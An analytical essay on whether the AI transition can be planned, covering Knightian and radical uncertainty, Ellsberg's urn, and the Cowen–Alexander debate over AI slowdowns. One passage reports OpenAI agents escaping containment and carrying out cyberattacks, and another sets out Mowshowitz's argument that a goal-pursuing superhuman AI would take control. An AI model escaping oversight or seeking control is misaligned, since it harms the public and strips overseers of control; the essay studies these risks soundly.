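# Radical uncertainty and the claim that the AI transition cannot be planned

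## The claim that the arrival of advanced AI cannot be planned

Economists and commentators disagree about whether a society can plan for the AI transition, the years in which AI comes to do most work that now needs human intelligence, with the social changes this brings. Some argue that the effects of advanced AI are so hard to foresee that any plan made in advance will fail, and that people should let the technology develop and deal with problems as they arise. This view draws on older ideas in economics about the limits of prediction, and it bears on whether governments or companies should slow AI development.

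The Bloomberg columnist Clive Crook stated the premise bluntly in *Investors Are Flying Blind Into the ‘Golden Age’* (2025). He was looking back on a year in which the United States had abandoned its norms on trade, budgets and central banking, while AI raised the prospect of a change perhaps as large as the move from farming to manufacturing. Everybody who claims to know where this leads, he wrote, "is either lying or deluded". He borrowed the term "radical uncertainty" from Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, who uses it for uncertainty that statistics cannot deal with. Crook was writing about the whole upheaval, tariffs and AI together, and he drew no conclusion about plans, treaties or the pace of research.

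Tim Worstall's *You can't plan in the face of ignorance*, published by the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, responds to a call for governments to get ahead of AI job losses with retraining, new industry and redistribution. When machines take over some work, he argues, they free people to do something else that other people want. Planning fails, in his view, because "we're all wholly ignorant" of what that will be, which is the one fact a planner would need. Surveys cannot find out, he says, because what people say they want differs from what they buy, so firms have to try things and see.

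Much of the 2026 debate began with *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement of three short paragraphs that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released in July. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and two colleagues organised it. It argues that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time, and that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the change and to "steer" AI towards complementing people. More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and Axios (2026) put the number near 2,000 two days later. Tyler Cowen, who wrote a well-known essay on how little anyone can foresee about AI, also signed.

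John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scornfully that policymakers were being asked to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Discussing the statement with Bourne on the Cato Institute's podcast, he argued that economists are bad at studying wholly new technologies and that more research into what "nobody can know" is a poor use of their time. He said governments could respond to job losses from AI if they happened, much as people fixed air safety problems as they arose.

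### Plans, adaptation and precaution

The argument depends on a narrow sense of "plan". A comprehensive plan is a scheme fixed in advance that sets goals and steps for the whole transition and relies on a forecast of its effects. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* comes close to this. It is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they do this through a slower research timeline, more openness from the AI laboratories, and power spread over more companies and countries.

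The forecast behind the scenario includes real economic growth of 50 percent in 2032, an average of 100 percent through 2037, and employment down to 12 percent. James Pethokoukis, a writer who favours faster technological progress, cites these figures in *FP! Week In Review #41*. He finds them absurd and distrusts the rest of the scenario because of them. The AI Futures Project calls its plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of", which suggests that it would accept revisions. Even so, someone who thinks the growth figures are worthless has reason to doubt any steps that depend on them.

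A scheduled national programme would also count, such as one that set out, before any jobs were lost, which workers to retrain and which industries to build up. A treaty is a less certain case. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, with checks on compliance because the parties do not trust each other. People could keep using today's safe applications. The agreement looks like a blueprint because it sets a rule in advance for an open-ended period. But it requires only the judgement that building superintelligence too early could end in catastrophe, not a figure for growth or employment, and the two sides would dispute whether that judgement amounts to "relying on a forecast".

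Adaptation means letting the technology develop and correcting harms as they appear. The Adam Smith Institute's *We do rather love this debate over AI and regulation* argues that people should be free to try everything, and that others should step in only once someone has proven actual harm. Andrew McAfee, a long-time co-author of Brynjolfsson's, favors a more active approach in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. He contrasts "permissionless innovation" with "upstream governance", his name for building guardrails before anyone knows the impacts. His rewrite of the open letter ends with a call for the capabilities to respond quickly to whatever AI brings. His version of adaptation therefore requires preparation, but of a general kind that assumes no particular future.

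Precaution means restricting or delaying an activity before its harm is proven. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans describes a proposal of this kind from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT who signed the July statement. Acemoglu would restrict AI to safe domains and treat it more like a laboratory-made pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans replies that this would stifle experimentation and leave what remained to a few. He thinks that if governments had taken this approach from the start, most people's present uses of AI would not exist. He would rather deal with the risks after they appear (*ex post*) than in advance (*ex ante*).

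Precaution and comprehensive planning are easy to confuse because both involve acting early. A rule against releasing a model before outsiders have tested it is a precaution, but it is not a plan for the transition.

### The argument step by step

No single author sets out the whole case in order. Put together from Crook, Worstall, Cochrane, McAfee and others, it runs like this:

1. Nobody can assign probabilities to the effects of advanced AI, or even list them.
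2. Nobody foresaw the effects of earlier major technologies.
3. A comprehensive plan works only if its makers foresee the effects.
4. Adaptation needs no such foresight.
5. People can correct the mistakes they make on the way.

Therefore societies should adapt.

Many people who don't object to planning accept something like premise 1. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reports that Korinek finds it "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next". Thompson (2026), in *Nobody Knows Anything*, concluded that "absolutely no one knows how the next few years will go" after a piece of science fiction about AI shook the stock market. Published figures vary widely. Leam (2026), in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*, cites scenarios from the AI company Anthropic in which the economy grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent a year, with 12 percent unemployment in the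 fastest-growth scenario.

Even the present is hard to measure. Lichtenberg describes how Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five ways to score how "exposed" a job is to AI. The scores disagree most about telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, whom everyone wants to flag as at risk. None of this quite establishes the premise. A set of three growth rates is still a list of possible outcomes, and rough probabilities are possible even when measures disagree widely. The evidence does support the more modest claim that nobody has a forecast precise enough to build a timetable on.

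Steam power is the usual example given for premise 2. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, reposted by DeLong (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765, and so could not have known whether the engine would create more jobs than it destroyed. The more general-purpose a technology is, meaning the more of the economy comes to use it and build on it, the less its inventors know about what it will do. Smith also cites Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years. Hospitals went on to hire more of them at higher pay.

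Cochrane uses history differently, to forecast that workers will find other jobs, as monks did after Gutenberg and farmers did after the tractor: "we've seen this movie over and over". If the past supports that forecast, then some effects of AI are foreseeable, and a planner may use the same record. Cochrane could answer that he predicts only a broad pattern, while a planner needs the particulars. I find this a fair answer, but it means giving up the strict form of premise 1, under which nobody could predict even the broad pattern.

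Premise 3 is close to true by definition, since a comprehensive plan is one that relies on a forecast, so any conclusion drawn from it applies only to plans of that kind. Premise 4 shows that adaptation is possible under ignorance, but not that it is best, because some precautions also need little foresight. Much of the argument therefore depends on premise 5. Cochrane's example of aeroplanes fits this premise well, because early aircraft were dangerous and people learned from the crashes. But the premise fails for any mistake that leaves nobody able to correct it.

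### The weak conclusion and the strong one

People tend to use "AI cannot be planned" to express two different conclusions. The weak one is that no blueprint for the transition will work, and the strong one is that nobody should slow AI development. Premises 1 to 3, if true, establish the weak conclusion but not the strong one, because a decision to go slower need not include a blueprint.

Uncertainty can make a detailed plan useless without being a reason to go faster, as Korinek's image of driving in fog illustrates. A driver who cannot see the road has no use for a minute-by-minute schedule of turns, and usually brakes. Whether braking is right depends on other facts, such as what may lie ahead and what is coming up behind.

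Acemoglu reasons much like the driver. He warns that when someone disrupts complex social relations "all kinds of unforeseen consequences can follow", and he asks for more attention to those consequences beforehand. Cochrane quotes this warning as an example of the thinking he opposes, in an earlier essay that The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* excerpts. Both men agree that the consequences are unforeseen, but they disagree about what to do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, goes further. Mint's *Stop panicking about AI. Start preparing* reports that he would support slower innovation to give society time to adapt.

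Smith treats the economy and security differently. He thinks that steering AI towards particular effects on jobs is "basically impossible" and that a panel of experts who tried would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random. He suspects that doing nothing may be best for the economy. But he also calls AI "a very severe security threat" and says that "we must act on that", though he does not say that the action should include a slowdown. His position shows only that doubt about economic planning does not settle what to do about security. Nolan, in *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, likewise admits that he does not know whether AI will bring abundance, dystopia or a burst bubble, and he concludes that people should prepare as they would for a hurricane that may miss them.

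Defenders of the strong conclusion have other arguments. Cochrane says that a slowdown in the United States would not slow China, that a regulator with power to approve models would use that power to censor them, and that governments mostly slow new technologies to protect somebody's income. These are serious objections to many proposals, but they are claims about rivals and governments, and a person who knew exactly what AI would do could still make all of them. Defending them requires evidence about states and regulators, and the unpredictability of AI adds little to that evidence.

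### The dispute over pace in autumn 2026

The difference became pressing when people who build AI began to ask for a slower pace. In *FP! Week In Review #43*, Pethokoukis (2026) noted with some surprise that by the start of August more than a thousand people in the industry had signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier". In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the laboratories had shared safety standards.

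On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Amodei cited a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had escaped containment and carried out cyberattacks. The damage was small, but he thought that a more capable swarm of agents, equally out of line with its makers' aims, could have caused a catastrophe.

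The Associated Press reported at the end of September, in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), that President Trump refused to hold the technology back. The laboratories still kept looking for ways to pace themselves. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in late November on how its models' pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had improved over time, and proposed that the industry use such figures as a measure for pacing.

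## Risk, Knightian uncertainty and radical uncertainty

The premise that nobody can put probabilities on the effects of advanced AI draws on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which economists have argued over for a century. The usual source for this distinction is *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), in which the American economist Frank Knight tried to explain why businesses make profits.

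### Knight's explanation of profit

In the theory that Knight inherited, competition pushes the price of a good down to what it costs to make, so perfect competition should leave no profit. Real firms make both profits and losses. Some economists attributed this to risk. Knight replied that a known risk cannot be the reason, because a business can turn it into an ordinary cost. Some champagne bottles burst, for example, but the share that bursts hardly changes, so the producer adds the loss to the price just as he adds wages. The owner of one building cannot treat the risk of fire this way, because nobody knows which building will burn, but an insurer who covers thousands can.

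Knight then described a case that no insurer can cover, in which a manufacturer is deciding whether to enlarge his factory. He cannot calculate the chance of success, as he could with dice, or look it up in a table, as he could with fires, because too few past decisions resemble this one. He hires workers and buys materials at fixed rates now, and later sells the product at a price he can only guess. If he guesses well, he keeps the difference as profit. Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the manufacturer's situation, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

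Knight also wrote that ordinary risk "does not preclude perfect planning", and he thought that true uncertainty did. This supports the claim that the AI transition cannot be planned, but other parts of the book weaken it. He held that there is no sharp line between measurable and unmeasurable cases, and that there is probably always some basis for comparison. The manufacturer in his example forms an opinion of his chances, judges how far to trust that opinion, and acts on both.

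Knight denied that the distinction between risk and uncertainty matters for a single, isolated decision. A measured probability is valuable because losses and gains offset each other over many cases, and a single case has no others to offset it. He added that sensible people rarely treat a decision as completely isolated, except when their whole fortune or their life is at stake. If AI could end in catastrophe, a society deciding how fast to develop it is close to that exception. Read literally, Knight gives no reason to think that not knowing the odds would change the right choice in that case.

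Knight's list of ways to deal with uncertainty includes pooling cases, leaving decisions to people who are good at them, and improving predictions, but also controlling the future and steering industry away from its more uncertain activities. The last of these is close to precaution. Knight did not think he had defended free enterprise. He wrote that his inquiry probably emphasised its defects, and that no single way of organising an economy suits every purpose.

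### Keynes on what nobody knows

John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, ranked examples by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain at all in his sense, a person's life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, how soon a new invention will become obsolete, and the place of private owners of wealth in society in 1970. He wrote that there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability about these: "We simply do not know." The last two examples closely resemble questions people now ask about AI.

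Dow (2019) explains in *Risk and uncertainty* that Keynes saw uncertainty as a matter of degree and measurable risk as the special case. He did not mean that all opinions about such matters are equally good, since people could still have grounds for a belief by weighing arguments and combining several lines of reasoning.

Keynes argued in his 1936 book that ignorance does not entitle anyone to assume that errors in either direction are equally probable. Marginal Revolution's *Keynes's General Theory, chapter 12* (2009) reproduces the passage. Calling all the possibilities equally likely makes their probabilities depend on how they are divided. If the possibilities are that AI will raise total employment or that it won't, a rise gets a probability of one half. If they are that employment will rise, fall or stay about the same, a rise gets one third, even though nobody has learned anything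 more about AI.

Keynes described how people act when they have to make decisions without knowing the future. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than it has been in the past, trust that prices sum up the prospects correctly, and copy one another. These habits work until they suddenly fail, and then fear or hope takes over. The piece of science fiction about AI that shook the stock market fits this description well. Keynes thought that this behavior makes investment fluctuate, and that the only self-correcting force comes late and to an uncertain degree. Cochrane argues that because nobody knows the future, matters should be left to people responding as they go, but Keynes started from much the same premise and concluded that markets made up of such people are unstable.

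### The betting argument

Frank Ramsey, a younger colleague of Keynes at Cambridge, thought that people have probabilities even where they have no statistics. In *Truth and probability*, Ramsey (1931) measured how strongly a person believes something by the bets she would accept. His full method uses preferences among outcomes, but a bet for money shows the idea. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. If 30 cents is the price at which she would either buy or sell it, her probability of rain is 30 percent.

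Her prices also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose she puts a price of 60 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if unemployment rises next year, and the same price on a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. If she prices each at 30 cents instead, the bookmaker buys both from her for 60 cents and she has to pay out $1. She is safe only if the two prices add up to $1, as the probabilities of an event and its opposite do. Ramsey argued in this way that anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can have a "book" made against her, meaning a set of bets that together are sure to lose her money.

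The American statistician Leonard Savage did without the bookmaker. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he laid down seven postulates about preferences among actions. He proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as though she had a single set of probabilities and maximised expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Here *p(s)* is her probability that the world is in state *s*, and *u(a, s)* is how much she values the result of action *a* in that state. She need not be aware of these numbers, and an observer can work them out from her choices.

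If Savage is right, Knight's manufacturer and a dice player are in much the same position, and so is somebody planning for AI. But the theory requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with each other. Somebody who was 95 percent sure that the economy would grow by 50 percent in 2032 could be consistent and still badly wrong. Ramsey and Savage therefore permit a planner to use probabilities, but they don't show that hers are good enough to build a timetable on. Critics of planning can accept the whole theory and still argue that they aren't.

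Mervyn King does not concede the point in *Embracing Uncertainty*, a talk from late 2025. He says Ramsey overlooked how rarely people bet on anything, because most are too sensible to bet with somebody who proposes a bet. He illustrates this with a story from the musical *Guys and Dolls*, in which a gambler's father warns him that a stranger will one day offer to bet that the jack of spades can jump out of a sealed pack and squirt cider in his ear. The father tells him to refuse, because if he accepts he will end up with an ear full of cider.

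He does find a gap in the betting argument, because the bookmaker needs a customer who will buy and sell at the same price. No bookmaker can trap someone who would buy the unemployment ticket only below 20 cents and sell it only above 70, and no single number describes her belief. But the cider story makes a different point. The son should refuse because the stranger has probably rigged the cards, and someone who assigns probabilities to everything can think that too.

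Ramsey had also moved away from the version of subjective probability that King attacks. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up treating it as psychology and treated it as a condition of consistency in the theory that people maximise expected utility. On that view, it does not matter how often anybody visits a bookmaker. Some bets are also impossible to decline. For example, a government that does nothing about AI has still made a choice and will face the results.

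### Ellsberg's urn

A better objection to Savage came from Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation. It involves an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion the player doesn't know. In the version on EconPort, an economics teaching site, drawing a winning colour pays $100. The player chooses between the top two bets in this table, and then between the bottom two.

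| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. Both times they choose the bet with known odds, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow.

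No single probability for black can explain both choices. Call it *b*. The probability of red is 1/3, so the probability of yellow is 2/3 − *b*. A player who prefers red to black must think that *b* is less than 1/3. If she prefers black or yellow to red or yellow, she must think that

2/3 > 1/3 + (2/3 − *b*),

which works out as *b* > 1/3. Her attitude to money can't explain it either. Every bet has the same two prizes, so anyone who would rather have $100 than nothing should simply pick the bet that she thinks likelier to win.

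Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly. He also thought the behaviour was deliberate and orderly, and offered a decision rule that describes it.

Savage's defenders say that the players are making a mistake. Yellow pays nothing in the top two bets and $100 in the bottom two, so it makes no difference within either pair. Without yellow, the two choices are identical. Savage had made it a postulate that a payoff shared by both bets should not affect the choice between them, as part of what he called the sure-thing principle.

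The mistake can cost money. Suppose a player holds two $100 bets on the same draw, one on black and one on red or yellow. Exactly one of them will win, so she is certain of $100. She pays $1 to swap black for red, and another $1 to swap red or yellow for black or yellow. Exactly one of her new bets will win, so she has spent $2 and is still certain of $100. Ellsberg's defenders can answer that this happens only if she forgets about one bet when she swaps the other. If she considered them together, she would see that she was already certain of $100 and would not pay to swap.

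The disagreement is about what makes a rule of choice rational. Savage offered his postulates as maxims that a reasonable person would want to obey after thinking about them. Ellsberg accepted that test and found reasonable people who, after thinking about the postulates, did not want to obey them. Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, says that Ellsberg's example created problems for Savage's theory as an account of how people ought to choose. The example may be weaker as evidence of how people actually choose. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, used a smaller urn and looked for the point at which people were indifferent between known and unknown odds. They found that dislike of unknown odds was only a secondary phenomenon. Their result bears on how common this dislike is, but it could be reasonable even if it is rare.

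Even if Ellsberg is right, his players know that the chance of black lies between zero and two thirds, and they choose without hesitation. They also tend to avoid the unfamiliar bet, which gives little support to letting an unfamiliar technology develop freely. But a slowdown has unknown effects too, so it isn't obvious which AI policy corresponds to betting on red.

### What people are uncertain about

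Ellsberg's players know that the ball will be red, black or yellow, so they have a complete list of outcomes and lack only the odds. Somebody who says that the effects of AI are uncertain may mean that we can list the possible effects but don't know their odds. She may also mean that some possible effects have not occurred to anyone who is choosing, which economists call unawareness. Knight mentioned it almost in passing, as events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. People also use "uncertain" when several experts have each worked out probabilities and disagree.

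It matters which of these a person means, because some make planning harder than others. Expert disagreement sometimes makes no difference to the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $1 trillion. On a simple comparison of expected costs, it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above one in a thousand, so an expert who says 1 percent and one who says 30 percent should both want it. When the odds are unknown, a planner can still compare how each option would do under each outcome, and decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing on that basis. Unawareness is harder to plan for, because a planner can add "something else" to her list and give it 10 percent, but she can't say how large the loss would be or what would help.

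Next year's scores on an existing AI benchmark are not very uncertain in any of these ways. A percentage score has to fall between 0 and 100, earlier models supply results to extrapolate from, and forecasters who disagree can soon check who was right. Forecasting these scores is close to Knight's example of fire insurance, although a new training method could break the trend. Economic growth is less like insurance because there are few comparable cases, but the possible outcomes are still easy to list. The AI Futures Project and Pethokoukis agree on what growth is but disagree about how likely those outcomes are.

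Human extinction is easy to name, but there are no past cases from which to calculate its probability. Some experts give probabilities anyway, and their estimates differ widely. This is expert disagreement if the estimates have a solid basis. Otherwise the odds are unknown, and averaging the estimates will not help. Extinction might also happen in a way nobody has thought of, but people can be aware of the possible outcome without knowing how it would happen.

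Institutions that nobody has invented yet are the clearest case of unawareness. Nobody can give the probability of a new kind of company or court that people might set up once AI does most of the work, because nobody can describe it. The same is true of the future jobs in Worstall's argument. But everybody already recognizes a rise in unemployment as a possible effect, and a planner could prepare for it without naming any of the new jobs. So the premise that nobody can even list the effects of AI is true of some effects and plainly false of others.

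### Kay and King's radical uncertainty

King and the economist John Kay drew the line in a different place in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They call uncertainty resolvable if people can remove it by looking something up or can describe it with a probability distribution. King's examples in his talk are the founding date of Trinity College, Cambridge, and the roll of dice. All other uncertainty is radical, including uncertainty about inventions nobody could have conceived of and about things people imagined long before anyone achieved them, such as space travel. The term therefore covers both unawareness and unknown odds, and someone who agrees that AI is radically uncertain could mean either.

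In *How to handle an uncertain future*, a review of Kay and King's book, Kuper (2020) reports their view that models work for systems that people understand well and that don't change much, such as a pack of cards or a rocket's path to Mercury, but fail for most things that involve human beings. King was governor of the Bank of England during the financial crisis of 2008, when central banks realised that their forecasting models had left out the financial system and so could not produce a crisis that began there. This was also a kind of unawareness, although the idea of a banking crisis was already familiar.

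Kay and King accept that people should form expectations about the future. Shortly before Covid spread around the world, they wrote that people must expect an epidemic from a virus "which does not yet exist". In the talk, King says that it would have been pointless to give a probability to a contagious virus emerging in Wuhan in December 2019, but that people knew pandemics were possible, "even likely". "Likely" is itself a rough probability, so his real objection is to false precision. He mocks the British budget for giving public borrowing to the nearest £0.1 billion as far ahead as 2030-31, and says that the chance of those numbers coming true is close to zero. He would rather have a discussion of the risks in words. This is a good argument against a plan for AI that depends on exact growth rates, but it is weaker against a plan that only needs a rough judgement of what is likely.

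Kay and King advise aiming for a good-enough outcome, guarding against catastrophe and choosing strategies that will survive a surprise. Kuper describes one of their examples, the American policy of containing the Soviet Union. Governments could tighten it when necessary, but it would also have worked if the Soviets had not wanted a war. The United States pursued this strategy deliberately for decades, so Kay and King can hardly think that uncertainty rules out all planning. Project Syndicate's *What to Do About Radical Uncertainty* applies their idea to companies, which succeed by recognising that the future is unknowable and acting accordingly. Companies have an advantage here because one can guess wrong and go bankrupt while the others carry on.

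Kuper finds the advice sound but not very surprising. He also thinks the authors are too generous about people, who often deal with open-ended mysteries by inventing conspiracy theories or picking scapegoats. This is a problem for anyone who would rely on adaptation, which requires people to notice what has gone wrong and respond sensibly.

King mentions AI once in the talk, as a good example of a technology that people can imagine in general terms but whose path they cannot predict. The mention comes in a passage on innovation, where he wants his audience to welcome uncertainty because, he says, there would be no new ideas without it. Alexander Fleming found penicillin because mould got into one of his dishes by accident, but he was already studying bacteria and knew what he was looking at. For pandemics, by contrast, King wants governments to make their health services more resilient before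 the next one comes.

The two pieces of advice are compatible because the stakes differed. Fleming's accident could have ruined a dish of bacteria, while Covid overwhelmed hospitals. King groups AI with penicillin and doesn't discuss whether it might also turn out like the virus. Calling AI radically uncertain can't settle that question, because both the mould and the virus were radically uncertain by his definition.

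## Tyler Cowen's argument and the charge that it is a fallacy

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that people who accept radical uncertainty should go ahead with AI. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he starts from the claim that nobody knows where AI will lead and ends by telling readers to "take the plunge". Critics accused him of treating ignorance about the outcome as if it meant safety.

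### Cowen's essay step by step

Cowen begins by saying that most living Americans have always known a world in which U.S. dominance kept them physically safe and no technology changed life radically. He expects AI to change life radically, and he thinks the war in Ukraine and the threat to Taiwan put that dominance and safety in doubt. He says hardly anyone is ready for such a period because hardly anyone has lived through one.

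Cowen argues that nobody can predict the medium-term or long-term results of a radical technology, and that people can predict the short-term results only imperfectly. His examples are the printing press, fossil fuels and fire. He concludes that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is "pretty unlikely". He calls human extinction a distant possibility, but says the same of every other specific future.

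Cowen also has an explanation for why people who think hard about AI so often become frightened. He argues that destroying things is easier than creating them, so the end of the world is easier to describe than the ways a society holds together. Someone who tries to work out the future from scratch will therefore keep finding ways for it to go wrong. At some point, Cowen says, a person's "inner Hayekian" has to take over, meaning the part of us that doubts that anyone can foresee how a whole society will develop.

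This is a reasonable warning about long chains of speculation. But it only explains how somebody might become pessimistic, and people can reach a true belief in that way too. Cowen also says most of us cannot imagine living through great upheaval. If he is right, we could just as easily underestimate the danger.

Cowen expects readers to object that they wouldn't board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that they can't choose "ongoing stasis", because the stable world is ending anyway. They can only decide whether to get something in return for the upheaval. He argues that AI would make intelligence widely available, help with other threats to human survival and perhaps prolong American leadership. If the United States waited, he says, it would get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He sees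 no chance of an international agreement, since governments can't even revive the World Trade Organization. Bari Weiss introduced Cowen (2023) to readers of The Free Press as an argument that the technology "cannot and will not be stopped".

Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some of it through his grant program, Emergent Ventures. This is consistent with his agnosticism, because researchers can study the faults of existing systems without knowing what society will look like in 2050. But his support does mean he accepts that some spending on safety is worthwhile before any disaster happens.

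### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what it was going to do, but they should not conclude from this that it was harmless.

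Alexander says he had trouble working out the strongest version of Cowen's argument, so he tries several. One appeals to base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near zero. Alexander replies that a species of human ancestor has produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, and the successor always wiped out the older species, which suggests a rate near 100 percent.

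He offers the second figure only to show that somebody has to argue for one comparison over the other. To do that, they would have to settle whether advanced AI is more like a printing press or a rival species, which requires discussing how AI systems work and what they may be able to do, a discussion Cowen had hoped to avoid.

Another version estimates the chance of extinction by counting scenarios, so the answer depends on how many are listed. If AI could turn out in a hundred ways and extinction is one of them, the chance seems to be 1 percent. The aliens in the starship might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, or they might have died long ago. Adding more possibilities to this list could bring the estimated chance of being killed below half a percent without making the ship any less dangerous. Keynes's objection to calling all possibilities equally likely applies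 here too.

Cowen is probably right that each specific scenario is unlikely, but extinction could still be much more likely than any one of them, because it could happen in many ways, such as through an engineered plague or a war that machines start. Similarly, each card in a shuffled pack has a 1 in 52 chance of being on top, but the chance that the top card is black is one half.

Alexander also considers the idea that people should treat anything unproven as impossible. He recalls doctors who said early in the Covid outbreak that there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did. Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility" rather than an impossibility, and Alexander asks what he means by that. It could mean 1 percent, the 5 to 10 percent that Alexander attributes to the median AI researcher in a survey, or even Alexander's own 33 percent.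 These estimates would justify very different amounts of caution.

Alexander's reply leaves out Cowen's actual reason for going ahead. Alexander quotes the passage about distant possibilities and then the call to take the plunge, but he ignores the paragraphs between them, where Cowen raises the example of the plane and answers that stasis isn't an option. Alexander refutes the claim that AI is safe because nobody knows what it will do, and some of Cowen's sentences can be read that way. But he doesn't answer the claim that slowing down would be no safer.

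### Whether ignorance means 50 percent

Alexander also claims that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, and this claim deserves the same scrutiny. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?" The words are nonsense, so there is no reason to favour yes over no, and each answer gets the same probability.

The rule fails when there are more than two answers. Suppose somebody hears three claims, that all bloxors are red, that they are all blue and that they are all green. If she gives each claim 50 percent, her probabilities add up to 150 percent, and a bookmaker like Ramsey's could take her money. Alexander could say that she isn't totally ignorant, because she knows that at most one of the claims is true. With that reply, the rule could still apply to nonsense words, but it wouldn't apply to AI, because we know that AI can't do more than one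 of the following: kill everyone, leave everyone alive but worse off, or leave everyone better off.

She could also decline to give a number. Saying 50 percent treats the greeblic bloxors like a fair coin, and people who share the preferences of Ellsberg's players would rather bet on the coin. People disagree more widely about whether to give unknown outcomes equal weight, but Alexander's case against Cowen doesn't depend on that rule. He doesn't use it to get his 33 percent, which he says came from thinking about the question a lot. He needs only the weaker, correct claim that a low probability requires reasons just as a high one does.

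### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, agrees with much of what Cowen says about technology. He thinks nearly every past invention was good for people, and he was willing to apply Cowen's reasoning to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. He disagrees about AI that is much more capable than humans. A printing press has no goals, but if a system is pursuing a goal, is smarter and faster than people, and can copy itself, Mowshowitz expects it to end up in control, because control is useful for almost any goal.

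Cowen mocked the fear of AI as a nine-part argument built on eight new concepts. Mowshowitz answers that his fear doesn't depend on such an argument, because he doesn't need to know what goal the system would have or how it would win. He says that an observer who saw humans first use fire could not have foreseen the steam engine, but might have guessed that humans would come to dominate the other animals. This is a good answer to the claim that only detailed scenarios can support a worry about extinction.

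Mowshowitz also argues that real agnosticism ought to make people more afraid, because very few of the ways matter could be arranged, or of the values an advanced mind could have, lead to a world with people in it. This argument is weaker because, like the argument about a hundred scenarios, it counts possibilities and treats the future as a random draw from them. Companies train AI systems towards the aims they want, and if the training works, it hardly matters how many bad minds are possible. Mowshowitz expects current safety methods to fail once systems become powerful enough. He may be right, but he needs that forecast to get from the number of bad outcomes to their probability.

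### Whether slowing down would be any safer

Cowen's argument does better if it is about the difference between two policies. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the United States develops AI at full speed, and *q* the chance if it slows down. Let *L* be the loss in a catastrophe and *B* the benefits that a slowdown would give up. On a simple comparison of expected costs, slowing down is worthwhile only if

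(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *B*.

If slowing down would not reduce the danger, *p* − *q* is zero and the slowdown has drawbacks but no benefit. This is true even if *p* is very high. Someone who argues this way isn't committing Alexander's fallacy, because she doesn't claim that AI is safe.

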